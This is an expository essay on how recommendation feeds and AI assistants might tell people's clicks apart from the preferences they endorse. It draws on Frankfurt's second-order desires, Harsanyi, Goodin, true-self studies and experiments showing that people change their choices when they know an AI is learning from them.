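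Suppose the viewer always does what he usually does, and the presence of his friends counts as an ancillary condition. Suppose also that he can choose to watch a car insurance advertisement. When his friends are there, he would rather sit through the advertisement than let them see him choose a humiliation clip.

| Options | Choice when alone | Choice with friends | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humiliation or cooking clip | Humiliation clip | Cooking clip | Neither above the other |
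| Humiliation clip or advertisement | Humiliation clip | Advertisement | Neither above the other |
| Cooking clip or advertisement | Cooking clip | Cooking clip | Cooking clip above advertisement |

An engineer can conclude from the viewer's choices that he is better off with the cooking clip than with the advertisement, but can't tell whether he is better off with the cooking clip or the humiliation clip. It is as if the man alone and the man among friends could each veto a conclusion, although Bernheim and Rangel don't claim that anyone literally has several selves.

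Counting a person's choices doesn't settle whether the private or the public ones show his real preference, because the totals depend on how often he is alone. In the earlier example, the viewer picked the humiliation clip 73% of the time when alone and 5% of the time with friends. He would pick it about 66% of the time overall if he were alone nine evenings out of ten, but 39% if he were alone every other evening. Bernheim and Rangel also object to counting because people may choose best under a condition that rarely occurs.

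They do allow an analyst to leave out some choices, such as those made by someone who misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left and step in front of a car coming from the right, which doesn't show that they don't mind being hit. Even without hard evidence of a mistake, an analyst may provisionally set aside choices made in situations like this, and then check whether the conclusions depend on leaving them out. For drug addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscience evidence that cues linked to a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so they would rely on choices made away from those cues. Similar evidence about the viewer, or a misleading title on the clip, would justify ignoring some of his clicks. Feeling ashamed afterward would not show that he had misunderstood, because he may have known exactly what he was choosing.

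Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping the choices that fit together and ignoring isolated anomalies. But they admit that any behavior looks coherent if the analyst considers a small enough part of it. This approach would not settle the viewer's case, because the choices he makes alone are consistent with one another, and so are the ones he makes among friends.

### The defender's best reply

A defender of private choices can object that the table wrongly treats the friends' company as a circumstance of the choice rather than part of the option. Watching a clip alone and watching it with friends are different experiences. The friends would still be there if somebody else picked the video, so their company is part of the option by Bernheim and Rangel's test. On this view, the viewer's preferences are consistent. He likes humiliation clips when he is alone and cooking clips when he is with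 friends, and a good feed would show him each at the right time.

The same reasoning strengthens the example of the doubter. She may lose her family if she speaks openly, so by staying silent in public she chooses silence with her family over honesty without them. That choice does not conflict with her choice to read in private, so her silence is not evidence against what her reading suggests.

An experiment could test the reply in the viewer's case. His friends could watch him pick a clip that he will see later, alone, on the train home. If he picks the humiliation clip in front of them, their company mattered only to the experience of watching, and the defender is right. If he picks the cooking clip, his choice for the same solitary train ride depends on who sees him make it. His public and private choices then really conflict, and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion again ranks neither clip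 above the other.

The defender could still say that the friends' opinion has nothing to do with what he will enjoy on the train. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about his motives that the choices themselves don't establish. Someone else could say that his friends remind him of what he cares about. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute over people who plan one thing and later do another. Some analysts trust the plan because it is free of temptation, while others trust the later choice because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Franklin and colleagues likewise note that people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

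The viewer's request for fewer humiliation clips is harder for the defender to explain. He made it through the feed's controls, without his friends having to know, so the defender can't dismiss it as a performance for an audience. If private choices show real preferences, the viewer really prefers both to watch the clips and to see fewer of them. Bernheim and Rangel would not treat the request as decisive, because a choice about one's future choices is still just a choice. To rank it above his clicks, an analyst would need a reason beyond the choices themselves, and asking him to choose between the request and the clicks would only raise the same question again.

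## The case for the preferences people endorse

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" offers a possible reason to rank the viewer's request above his clicks. The request expresses a view about the desire to watch that his clicks express.

### The unwilling addict

Frankfurt calls a desire to do or have something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

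Some second-order desires are only wishes to have a certain feeling. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave their drug so that he can understand them better, but does not want to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in what he calls second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that makes them act.

Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to take it. This unwilling addict wants to act on the second desire but acts on the first. According to notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thinks the man can meaningfully say that what moves him to take the drug is "a force other than his own." Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. A third, the willing addict, is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

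Frankfurt's three addicts all take the drug, so a record of what they took would not tell them apart. Three men could likewise leave identical click logs even if one hates his habit of watching humiliation clips, one has never thought about it and one would happily defend it. Frankfurt argues that we are persons because we care which desires move us. Developers who train a feed only on clicks treat every user as what he calls a wanton, someone who doesn't care which desires move him.

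### Why serve what people endorse

Suppose the unwilling addict hires an assistant to do his shopping and tells him in the morning never to buy the drug. Every evening the addict begs for it. An assistant who looks only at how often the addict begs will buy the drug. He will have predicted his employer's behavior accurately, but he will also have helped the craving win over the desire to abstain, which is the one the addict wants to prevail.

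The argument for endorsed preferences is that an AI system working on someone's behalf should help with the desires that person endorses. People have to live with the results of their desires, so they have a better claim than an engineer to decide which ones deserve help. Endorsed preferences don't have to be high-minded. Someone who is content to spend an evening watching cat videos endorses that preference, and replacing the videos in their feed with lectures would go against it.

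Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance...*, apply a similar idea to recommendation feeds. They contrast revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make if they had enough information, better options and enough self-control. Many users complain about the outrage in their feeds but still engage with it. They may underestimate how it affects them over time, see nothing better on offer or give in to an impulse. Lazar and colleagues propose building feeds on language models so that users could tell the feed what they want.

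Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call a preference about a preference a meta-preference. For example, someone might enjoy a film but wish they didn't (a guilty pleasure), or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves (a "guilty hatred"). They say meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change their wish to be healthy. If that is right, meta-preferences are a better guide for a system that will serve someone for years. But stability alone is a weak reason to rely on them, since prejudices can be stable too.

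### Harsanyi's true preferences and Goodin's laundering

Moral philosophers who want to satisfy people's preferences have long had to decide which preferences count. *Individual preferences and social justice* quotes one of them, the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi, who concluded that "in the end, social utility is defined in terms of people's personal preferences."

Harsanyi meant only some preferences. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he separates a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behavior shows, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. A man who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking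 it is water, has a manifest preference for drinking it and a true preference not to drink it. As Heath (1988) explains in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Harsanyi wanted to exclude decisions that seem to result from rashness or strong excitement.

To find someone's true preferences in Harsanyi's sense, an observer has to imagine how that person would choose in better conditions. Frankfurt's second-order volitions don't require this, because the person already has them. The viewer wants to stop being moved by the clips and has said so.

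Harsanyi also excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, even when they survive calm and informed reflection. He argues that utilitarians care about people's preferences out of goodwill toward them as members of one moral community, and that the part of a person that wishes others harm has no claim to be considered. This exclusion protects other people rather than correcting a mistake about what the sadist wants, since a sadist who reasons perfectly may still want to hurt people.

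The philosopher Robert Goodin illustrates the problem in *Laundering preferences* (1986). If only the amount of satisfaction matters, feeding a starving man is no better than indulging his sadism to the same degree. Goodin distinguishes two remedies. An output filter counts every preference but forbids certain results, as a constitutional right does. An input filter removes some preferences before they are added up, which is the laundering of his title. He argues that a theory based on preferences can justify some of this laundering on its own terms, because people prefer to have some of their preferences and not others. People also do some of the laundering themselves when they decide things together, since they leave out wishes they could not defend in public, so an audience can help them act on preferences they endorse.

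Sen and Williams describe a case that shows why endorsement isn't enough when people's preferences conflict. Mr. A doesn't want to read a book, but he wants even more for Ms. B not to read it. Sen and Williams argue that his second desire need not count for more just because it is stronger, since it concerns her reading. The elders in the doubter's community may want her to stop reading more than she wants to continue, and they may endorse that wish after years of reflection. Their endorsement gives them a good claim to decide what they read, but not what she reads.

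The viewer's feed might show fewer humiliation clips for two separate reasons. He disowns his desire to watch them, and the clips harm the strangers in them. The second reason would apply even if he were proud of his taste. A company that removed the clips for the strangers' sake should say so, rather than tell him he never really wanted them.

### Performance and shame

An endorsement is an attitude a person holds on reflection. People sometimes say they endorse things because someone is listening, as the doubter does when she professes her faith. If engineers treated every declaration as an endorsed preference, they would reproduce what Kuran calls preference falsification, which is a good reason not to take people at their word. They can get better evidence of what the doubter endorses by asking her where her neighbors can't hear.

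Privacy doesn't stop her from imagining a listener, however. *The True Self*, a 2011 post on the blog The Dish, discusses the philosopher Joshua Knobe's example of Mark Pierpont, a follower of the "ex-gay" movement, which encouraged Christians to overcome their attraction to people of the same sex. Pierpont felt that attraction and sincerely wished to be rid of it. He fits Frankfurt's description of the unwilling addict, but many people would say he needed to be rid of the shame instead.

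Sen and Williams similarly argue that people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or that social conditioning may have kept them from wanting it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on AI systems that change what people want, cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences at face value when unequal power has shaped them.

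Discounting every attitude a person learned from others would discount too much. The viewer may have learned to dislike cruelty because his mother once marched him next door to apologize to a boy he had mocked. A more useful test is whether people keep an attitude once they understand how they came by it. The viewer can remember that afternoon and still think his mother was right. The doubter might realize that she kept believing mainly because she feared losing her family, which is no evidence that her religion is true. The test won't catch every case, because people who are deeply ashamed may also defend whoever taught them to be ashamed.

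Engineers can limit the damage by separating a request to see less of something from trying to change the person. If a man like Pierpont asks his feed to stop showing him gay dating videos, it can comply without anyone deciding which part of him is authentic, but engineers should not then design it to make him straight. Ashton and Franklin point out that people have preferences about how their preferences change, and a request for fewer videos is not consent to changing them.

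### Huckleberry Finn

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly raises a deeper difficulty in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), using Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is traveling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping someone escape slavery is stealing from the owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When two armed men ask who is on the raft, Huck can't bring himself to give Jim up and lies to protect him. Afterward, he thinks he was too weak to do right.

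Huck's impulse is better than the principle he uses to condemn it. Arpaly gives him more credit than readers who think he acts on blind sympathy. During the journey, he talks with Jim, sees his hopes and fears, and comes to perceive him as a person, though he never concludes that slavery is wrong. On her reading, he acts for good moral reasons that he doesn't recognize as such. An AI assistant that served only Huck's endorsed preferences would have helped him turn Jim in.

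One answer is that Jim's freedom was never Huck's to decide. As with the elders, people aren't entitled to help in acting on a preference about somebody else's life, even if they endorse it, so the assistant should refuse no matter what Huck thinks or feels. This protects Jim, but the same conflict can arise when nobody else is at risk. Suppose the doubter still believes that reading the accounts is a sin. She promises herself every morning that she will stop, but goes back every night because the arguments seem good to her. By Frankfurt's standard, she is an unwilling reader, and her feed should help her quit.

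Arpaly's reading suggests a way to tell the doubter from the addict. Huck's reluctance responds to what he learns about Jim, and the doubter's interest responds to the quality of the arguments, so she might lose interest if someone refuted them. The addict's craving would persist however much evidence he saw that the drug is bad for him. An impulse that keeps responding to reasons may show something that the person's principles leave out. That doesn't entitle a feed to overrule the doubter, but it is a good reason to ask her again before helping her suppress her interest.

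### When reflection gives no single answer

Frankfurt's hierarchy can have more than two levels. The viewer wants to watch the clips and wants not to want to, but he may also be tired of feeling guilty about a few videos and wish he minded less. Ashton and Franklin accept that there can be any number of levels. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, objects that the hierarchy is normative as well as descriptive. Frankfurt not only describes some desires as being about others but also gives the higher ones authority, which requires further argument.

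Frankfurt answered in 1971 that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with one desire. This works for people who make up their minds, but the viewer may be disgusted with himself on Monday and find the whole matter silly on Saturday.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging by hindsight. They describe people as having several layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values, and say it is unclear which should have authority. One of their constraints on an AI system is

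D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where τ is the whole course of someone's dealings with the system, θ_T is what the person prefers at the end, D is how dissatisfied they then are with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will accept. Suppose users rate their regret from 0 to 10 and the limit is 2. If the viewer looks back on a month of his feed and rates his regret at 6, the feed has failed, however much he clicked.

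The result depends on when the month of hindsight ends. A year of humiliation clips might also harden the viewer until he no longer minds them, which would bring his regret down to 0. Later approval is good evidence only if the system didn't create it. Kanwal and Tran therefore add limits on manipulation, and Ashton and Franklin warn that a system could change people's meta-preferences to make its other effects on them look legitimate.

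When a person reflects and reaches no stable answer, a developer can conclude that the person has no endorsed preference on the matter yet. This is a problem because a feed must still show something, but it doesn't mean that the person's clicks were their real preference.

### Who decides what counts as reflection

Any appeal to what someone would want on reflection requires somebody to decide how long the person must reflect, and how calm and well informed they must be. An elder might say that a church member with doubts should decide after a month of prayer with her pastor. A former believer might recommend a month away from the community. Both can describe their month as careful reflection, but each can probably guess how it would turn out, so an engineer who chooses between them largely chooses the answer.

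The philosopher Richard Arneson, whose view Voorhoeve discusses, measured people's welfare by how far they satisfy their ideally rational preferences about their own lives. Voorhoeve adds the restriction that, as far as is reasonable, people should be able to recognize in any such measure the things they want for themselves. If the doubter would see only the elder's or the engineer's wishes in her supposedly ideal preferences, that counts against those preferences as a measure of her welfare.

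The danger of paternalism is smaller when a system relies on reflection that people have actually done. The viewer has made his request, and the system can act on it without a theory of what a wiser viewer would say. People can also set the conditions for reflection themselves, for instance by telling the feed to ask for their preferences on Sunday mornings. People often reflect badly, so this approach leaves some mistakes uncorrected. But the alternative is to let a company overrule what its users say because of what it thinks hypothetical, wiser versions of them would want.

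### Where observers see the true self

The argument so far has mostly assumed that an observer can judge which side of a conflict a person endorses. Experiments on how people think about the "true self" give reason to doubt this. In three studies, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to believe everyone has something deep inside motivating them to behave well.

Participants in the first study read about people who had changed, such as a deadbeat father who became a loving one, or the reverse. They then said whether the change came from the person's true self, the deepest part of their being, or from a "surface self" learned from others. They were more likely to choose the true self when the change was for the better.

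The two original studies were fairly small, with 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 68% of improvements to the true self, compared with 54% of changes for the worse. The difference was much larger for alcoholism. When someone overcame it, 65% of participants credited the true self, but only 35% did when someone became an alcoholic. The pattern appeared for six of the eight kinds of moral change. For one of the other two, which involved a boss, more people chose the true self when the change was for the worse.

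The second study matters more here because it compared observers with different values. Participants read about changes that liberals tend to approve of, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, and changes that conservatives tend to approve of, such as an atheist becoming religious. They rated on a nine-point scale how much each change showed the person's true self emerging. The table shows Lee and Feldman's average ratings.

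| Observers | Changes toward liberal values | Changes toward conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Both groups read the same descriptions, so the disagreement came from the observers. The effect was also much larger than in the original study.

Newman and colleagues found in their third study that the tendency did not depend on whether a feeling or a belief was responsible for the behavior, which is evidence against the idea that people simply regard feelings as more authentic than beliefs. *The True Self*, by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, reports that liberals place same-sex desire in a person's true self, while conservatives do not. But when participants considered a man who approves of same-sex couples and is still repulsed by them, many assigned both the approval and the repulsion to his true self. People can therefore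 see an inner conflict as part of who someone really is. The writer Noah Millman took this view of Pierpont in a reply that The Dish quotes, arguing that the real man was the one in conflict.

Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. Its contents depend on the observer, and people insist that somebody is good deep down whatever the evidence. Suler also rejected the idea of a true self, but because he saw it as a value judgment about parts of a person that are equally real.

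These findings cast doubt on the judgment most people make about the viewer and the doubter. Readers who dislike cruelty and value free inquiry will tend to see the viewer's clips as foreign to him and the doubter's reading as her own. An elder would probably say that her faith reflects who she really is and that her doubts are a passing temptation. Neither the reader nor the elder has learned anything about her from their own reaction. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue that moral judgments also affect what observers think a person values, so asking raters about someone's values instead of their true self would not avoid the problem.

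This criticism applies less to endorsement than to the true self, because endorsement is an attitude that the person either has or lacks. If the viewer says he wants fewer clips, an observer who loves the clips can record his answer as accurately as one who hates them. But the more the observer relies on what the viewer would say under ideal conditions, rather than what he said, the more the observer's own values can influence the conclusion. So "he really wants to stop" is a useful claim only if it means something like "he has thought about it and asked for help stopping."

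### Two different distinctions

The dispute over whether private or public behavior is more real conflates whether anyone observes an act with whether the person endorses the desire behind it. People can act on desires they endorse, or on ones they don't, whether or not anyone is watching.

| | The person endorses it | The person disowns it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unobserved** | Secret charity: a man pays his neighbor's overdue rent and never tells anyone. | Private cruelty: a woman torments a stranger from a throwaway account and is disgusted with herself the next day. |
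| **Observed** | Public kindness: a teenager sits with a bullied classmate at lunch and would do it again. | Public conformity: an employee laughs at his boss's racist joke and despises himself for it. |

People who trust private behavior usually think of the secret donor and the laughing employee, while those who distrust it think of the woman with the throwaway account. Both sides have real cases, but neither can draw a general rule from them.

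If the viewer's request is sincere, his late-night viewing is in the same category as private cruelty, because he does it unobserved and disowns it, whereas he endorses the cooking clips he chooses among friends. If the doubter stands by her reading, it is in the same category as secret charity, because she does it unobserved and endorses it. Her professions of faith are then like the employee's laugh, observed but not endorsed. An engineer who always trusts private choices will therefore be right about the doubter and wrong about the viewer, and the reverse is true of one who always trusts public choices.

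The two cases would be reversed if the viewer and the doubter endorsed different things. If the viewer asked for fewer clips only to feel respectable and would defend his taste on reflection, then he endorses what he watches unobserved. If the doubter sincerely regards her reading as a sin, then she disowns it, although Huck's example is a reason not to treat her judgment as final.

The doubter's public statements also show that people can approve of saying something without believing it. She may reject the creed she recites and still think reciting it is her best option while her family might shun her for keeping silent. Asking whether she "endorses" what she says in public would confuse her view of the creed with her view of reciting it. It would be clearer to ask whether she would still recite it if nobody would punish her for keeping silent.

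### Asking in private, later and with the act in view

If behavior can't show which desires a person endorses, somebody has to ask them. The objections above suggest that the person should answer in private, some time after the act, and while considering the act itself.

Asking people in private keeps them from performing for an audience. The doubter can't answer honestly on a shared screen, or if she suspects an elder might see her reply. But private answers don't have to be anonymous. The university graduates who filled in Kreuter and colleagues' web survey were identifiable, and they still answered more accurately than those who spoke to an interviewer. A feed also has to match each answer to the person who gave it. Even a question that looks safe may be too risky for someone in the doubter's position, so she must be able to skip it without the system inferring anything from the skip.

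The delay gives craving and excitement, which Harsanyi wanted to set aside, time to pass. At midnight, with the next clip about to play, the viewer can't easily judge what he wants from his evenings. He could judge better the next morning, but a year would be too long to wait, because he would have forgotten the evening and the feed might have changed him.

Asking people about specific things they did guards against empty answers. The young people Kim and colleagues interviewed said they wanted high-quality content, but almost anyone would agree to that. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should tell users what it has inferred about them, for example that they like musicals from the 1970s, and let them confirm or reject it. The feed could show the viewer that he watched eleven clips last week in which somebody was humiliated and finished nine of them, then ask whether he wants more,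 fewer or about the same. Whether he endorsed or rejected what he had watched, his answer would be more informative than his clicks.

Concrete details can also change what people decide. Late in Twain's novel, Huck writes to Jim's owner to say where Jim is, and feels washed clean of sin. He is alone and has had plenty of time to think. Then he remembers particular nights on the raft when Jim stood Huck's watch as well as his own so that Huck could sleep. He tears up the letter, though he expects to go to hell for it. Remembering what Jim had done changed his choice but not his principle, so someone who asked him only about the principle would have missed the memories that mattered most.

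People's answers also apply only to the question they were asked. If the doubter says, in private and a week later, that she wants to keep reading the accounts, that is a good reason for her feed to keep showing them, but she has not said that she wants to leave her faith. She may even be hoping to find an argument that restores it.

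## How people act when they know a machine is learning from them

When the viewer answers a feed's question about whether he wants more humiliation clips or fewer, he can guess that his answer will change what he sees, so he is giving an instruction as well as reporting what he wants. Once he realizes that the feed also learns from what he clicks and watches, those choices become instructions too, because finishing a clip tonight may bring more like it tomorrow.

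People seem to be less embarrassed in front of machines, which won't think less of them for what they watch, as a friend might. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) cites research in which people cheated more on a coin-tossing task when they reported to a machine than when they reported to a person. But people have another reason to change their behavior when a machine is learning from it, because what they do may affect how the machine later treats them or others.

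### Turning down money to teach an AI

Treiman and colleagues studied this using the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split some money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Unlike the recipient in a dictator game, a responder can punish a stingy offer, but only by giving up her own share. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In earlier experiments, people tended to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

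In the first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds online as responders. In each round they received an offer of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. They told the 103 in the control group nothing about training. Participants who were training the AI rejected more unfair offers, defined as $3 or less, than the control group did. The two groups accepted fair offers about equally often, and the researchers detected no difference in how either group treated offers from an AI and offers from a person.

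Participants may have rejected these offers to earn more later. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round as a bonus, and the researchers promised 15% in the later session. Turning down $2 therefore cost at most 10 cents. If the rejection taught the AI to offer $5 instead, the participant could gain an extra 45 cents later.

The second experiment tested this explanation. In it, 127 people trained an AI that they would meet, 107 trained one that only other participants would meet, and 101 were in a control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no detectable difference between the two. They also rejected slightly more of the fair offers, probably because some of them thought $4 was too little.

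Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want to make AI fair even if only others will benefit. They also suggest a less generous explanation, that participants hoped others would do the same for them.

Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents only if the computer picked that round out of 24, so the expected cost was less than one cent. People also accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher, so we can't tell from these experiments how much anyone would pay to make an AI fair.

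### Teaching or feeling watched

Participants who were training the AI saw a picture of a webcam on their screens, with a reminder that the AI would learn from their response. The control group saw neither. The picture may have made people feel watched, so they may have rejected unfair offers partly to look principled.

The researchers later repeated the experiment without the webcam. People still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, which carries a 2024 newspaper report. The webcam therefore can't explain the whole effect. But participants knew that somebody would use their choices, and some may have guessed that the researchers hoped to see fairness.

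A newer study, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), helps separate the effect of knowing about AI training from the effect of thinking about it. Some participants could decide whether to allow the training and whether to read how it would affect future participants. Most allowed it without reading the explanation, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers.

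People who agreed without reading did not change their choices, which suggests that a vague sense of being observed is not enough to change behavior. However, participants chose whether to read, and people who care more about fairness may also be more curious about what an AI will learn from them. In a second experiment, people spent no longer on a detailed explanation than on a brief one, and both changed their behavior about as much.

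Users of real platforms also often accept terms they haven't read. If they resemble these participants, most of what a platform records is ordinary behavior, but some of it comes from a minority who are trying to teach the platform something, and nobody can tell from the log which choices are which.

### Habit, intuition and deliberate lessons

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. They invited participants back to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. The original session had taken about five minutes, and Government Technology reports that participants returned two or three days later.

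The researchers interpret this as a habit. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or the training may have convinced them that they shouldn't accept unfair offers. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that people will return to their ordinary behavior when told that the training is over.

The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from WashU, the researchers' university, Kool says participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. The experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

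In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) changed the task so that the AI would learn how to respond to offers, and some participants would later make offers to it themselves. A participant who accepted $2 would earn that money and also teach the AI to accept $2, so she could later offer it $2 and keep $8. Accepting unfair offers would therefore earn participants the most, but those who were training the AI rejected them.

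The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. This agrees with *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, in which 306 people responded to 20 offers. Those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking accepted more of the offers.

But people can also give up money after careful thought. Someone might decide that an AI should refuse unfair offers because proposers will then have to make better ones. The 2025 results are evidence against the idea that most participants were calculating their own profit, but they don't show whether participants would endorse their rejections on reflection. A better test would be to ask them a week later whether they wanted the AI to copy what they had done.

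### Biased data or better data

Treiman and colleagues see the change in behavior as a problem for AI systems meant to learn people's preferences without bias. A system trained on these choices would overestimate how often people reject low offers in ordinary life.

One could also see the data as better than ordinary data. Participants had a chance to influence how a machine would treat people, and they gave up a little money to make it fairer. If developers want to know how an AI should behave, these choices seem closer to an answer than a record of what people will put up with.

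The right view depends on what the system is for. Suppose that 60 people in 100 would normally accept $3, but only 45 would accept it while training an AI. A system that predicts whether a stranger will take $3 should use the first figure. A system that decides how much to offer people has reason to consider the second as well, because 15 people refused money they would normally have taken in order to teach it that $3 is too little.

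Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car. People who know they are training one might drive especially carefully, and the car might learn to drive perfectly. That could be dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, so Treiman thinks the car might need to learn to run them too. The car at least needs data on ordinary driving to predict whether the driver behind it will stop. Careful driving might still show which risks people think nobody should take, but drivers focused on setting a good example may forget about the car behind them.

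People may also disagree about what to teach an AI. Almost everyone would call an offer of $1 out of $10 unfair, but Treiman and colleagues point out that people disagree about how to allocate kidneys fairly. Some would give priority to the patients who have waited longest, and others to the youngest or the most urgent cases. If each group tried to teach an AI its own view, what the AI learned would depend on which group taught it the most.

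### Showing and doing

People also do a task differently when they are teaching it, even if their goals stay the same. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook teaching a beginner might make a point of washing her hands where he can see, so that he learns to keep raw meat away from other food.

Their experiments used a simpler task, in which people moved across a board of tiles to reach a goal. White tiles were always safe, but colored ones could take away points. Suppose a player knows that orange tiles are safe, and her shortest route to the goal crosses four white tiles. She can take that route if she only wants to reach the goal, but someone watching will learn nothing about orange tiles. To teach them, she can take a six-step route that crosses an orange tile. The detour is a clear signal that orange tiles are safe, because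 she would have no reason to step on one if she lost points for it.

Ho and colleagues tested this by having 58 people cross boards with three colors of tile. Some participants only had to earn points for themselves. Others knew that another person would study their route and then play on a different board, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. The participants who were teaching crossed a greater variety of safe tiles, and some went back and forth over them. They made an average of 1.38 return visits to tiles, compared with 0.10 for the others.

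The researchers then gave the routes to a program that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behavior. Although the program assumed that everyone was simply doing the task, it learned which tiles were safe more accurately from people who were teaching than from people who were not.

### Mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching

A learner that knows someone is teaching it can draw stronger conclusions, including from what the teacher leaves out. But it may wrongly assume that a person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares this mistake with the opposite one, failing to recognize that a person is teaching, and illustrates both with a robot that has to work out whether it may walk on the grass.

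Suppose the robot visits 100 gardens, and walking on the grass is allowed in 50 of them. In each garden, it watches a person who knows the rule. Where walking on the grass is allowed, an ordinary walker does so half the time and otherwise uses the pavement. A teacher always walks on the grass there, to show that it is allowed. Where it is forbidden, everyone uses the pavement.

The robot now sees somebody on the pavement. If it assumes she is an ordinary walker, it should expect to see this in 75 of the 100 gardens, and the grass is allowed in 25 of those. It concludes that the grass has a one-in-three chance of being allowed, so it has reason to ask. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. When she is an ordinary walker, the robot that assumes she is teaching will be certain and wrong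 in 25 gardens.

The opposite mistake does less harm. Suppose she is teaching and the robot assumes she isn't. If she walks on the grass, the robot still learns that walking on it is allowed. If she keeps to the pavement, the robot correctly concludes that the grass is probably forbidden, but is less sure than it could be.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds whenever the person and the robot share the same goal. Write H₀ for a person behaving normally and H₁ for one who is teaching. Write R₀ for a robot that assumes normal behavior and R₁ for one that assumes teaching. If U is how well the pair does, then

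U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

R₁, the robot that looks for lessons, is the best possible response to a teacher, so it does at least as well with a teacher as R₀ does. Teaching is meant to help R₀, so R₀ does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person. R₀ is the best response to an ordinary person, so R₁ can't do better than R₀ with one. The worst pairing is therefore R₁ with an ordinary person.

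They also tested their result on the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected. As the proof predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they weren't did more damage than the reverse. Unexpectedly, the program that assumed ordinary behavior did at least as well even with people who were trying to teach. One reason may be that only 70% of the people told to teach fit the researchers' model of a teacher better than their model of an ordinary player. This explains only part of the result, and a model that predicted people's moves better did not help the program learn the rules.

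A feed built to assume the viewer was teaching it would treat every clip he finished as a request for more. It is safer to assume that he was just watching. But the proof applies only if he and the feed share a goal, and a company that profits from his viewing time may have a different one.

### Steering a feed

Some users deliberately train their feeds. Treiman told reporters that she swipes quickly past certain videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how people change their behavior to do this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. Companies usually assume that a user's response to a song depends on the song, not on how the user thinks the algorithm will use the response.

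The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behavior to learn about people's tastes in music. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those told that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time.

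Participants may have taken the description as a hint about what the researchers wanted. But the promise of recommendations also changed their behavior, which suggests that many were trying to get better songs. In a survey, nearly half of the participants said they steered the platforms they used in everyday life.

Cen and colleagues describe a naive user as someone who does whatever is most enjoyable now, and a strategic user as someone who also considers future recommendations. Suppose a viewer would get 3 points of enjoyment from finishing a humiliation clip, but believes that finishing it will bring more such clips and make each of the next five evenings 1 point worse. A naive viewer finishes the clip and gains 3 points. A strategic viewer expects a total of 3 − 5 = −2 points if he finishes it and 0 if he skips it, so he skips it.

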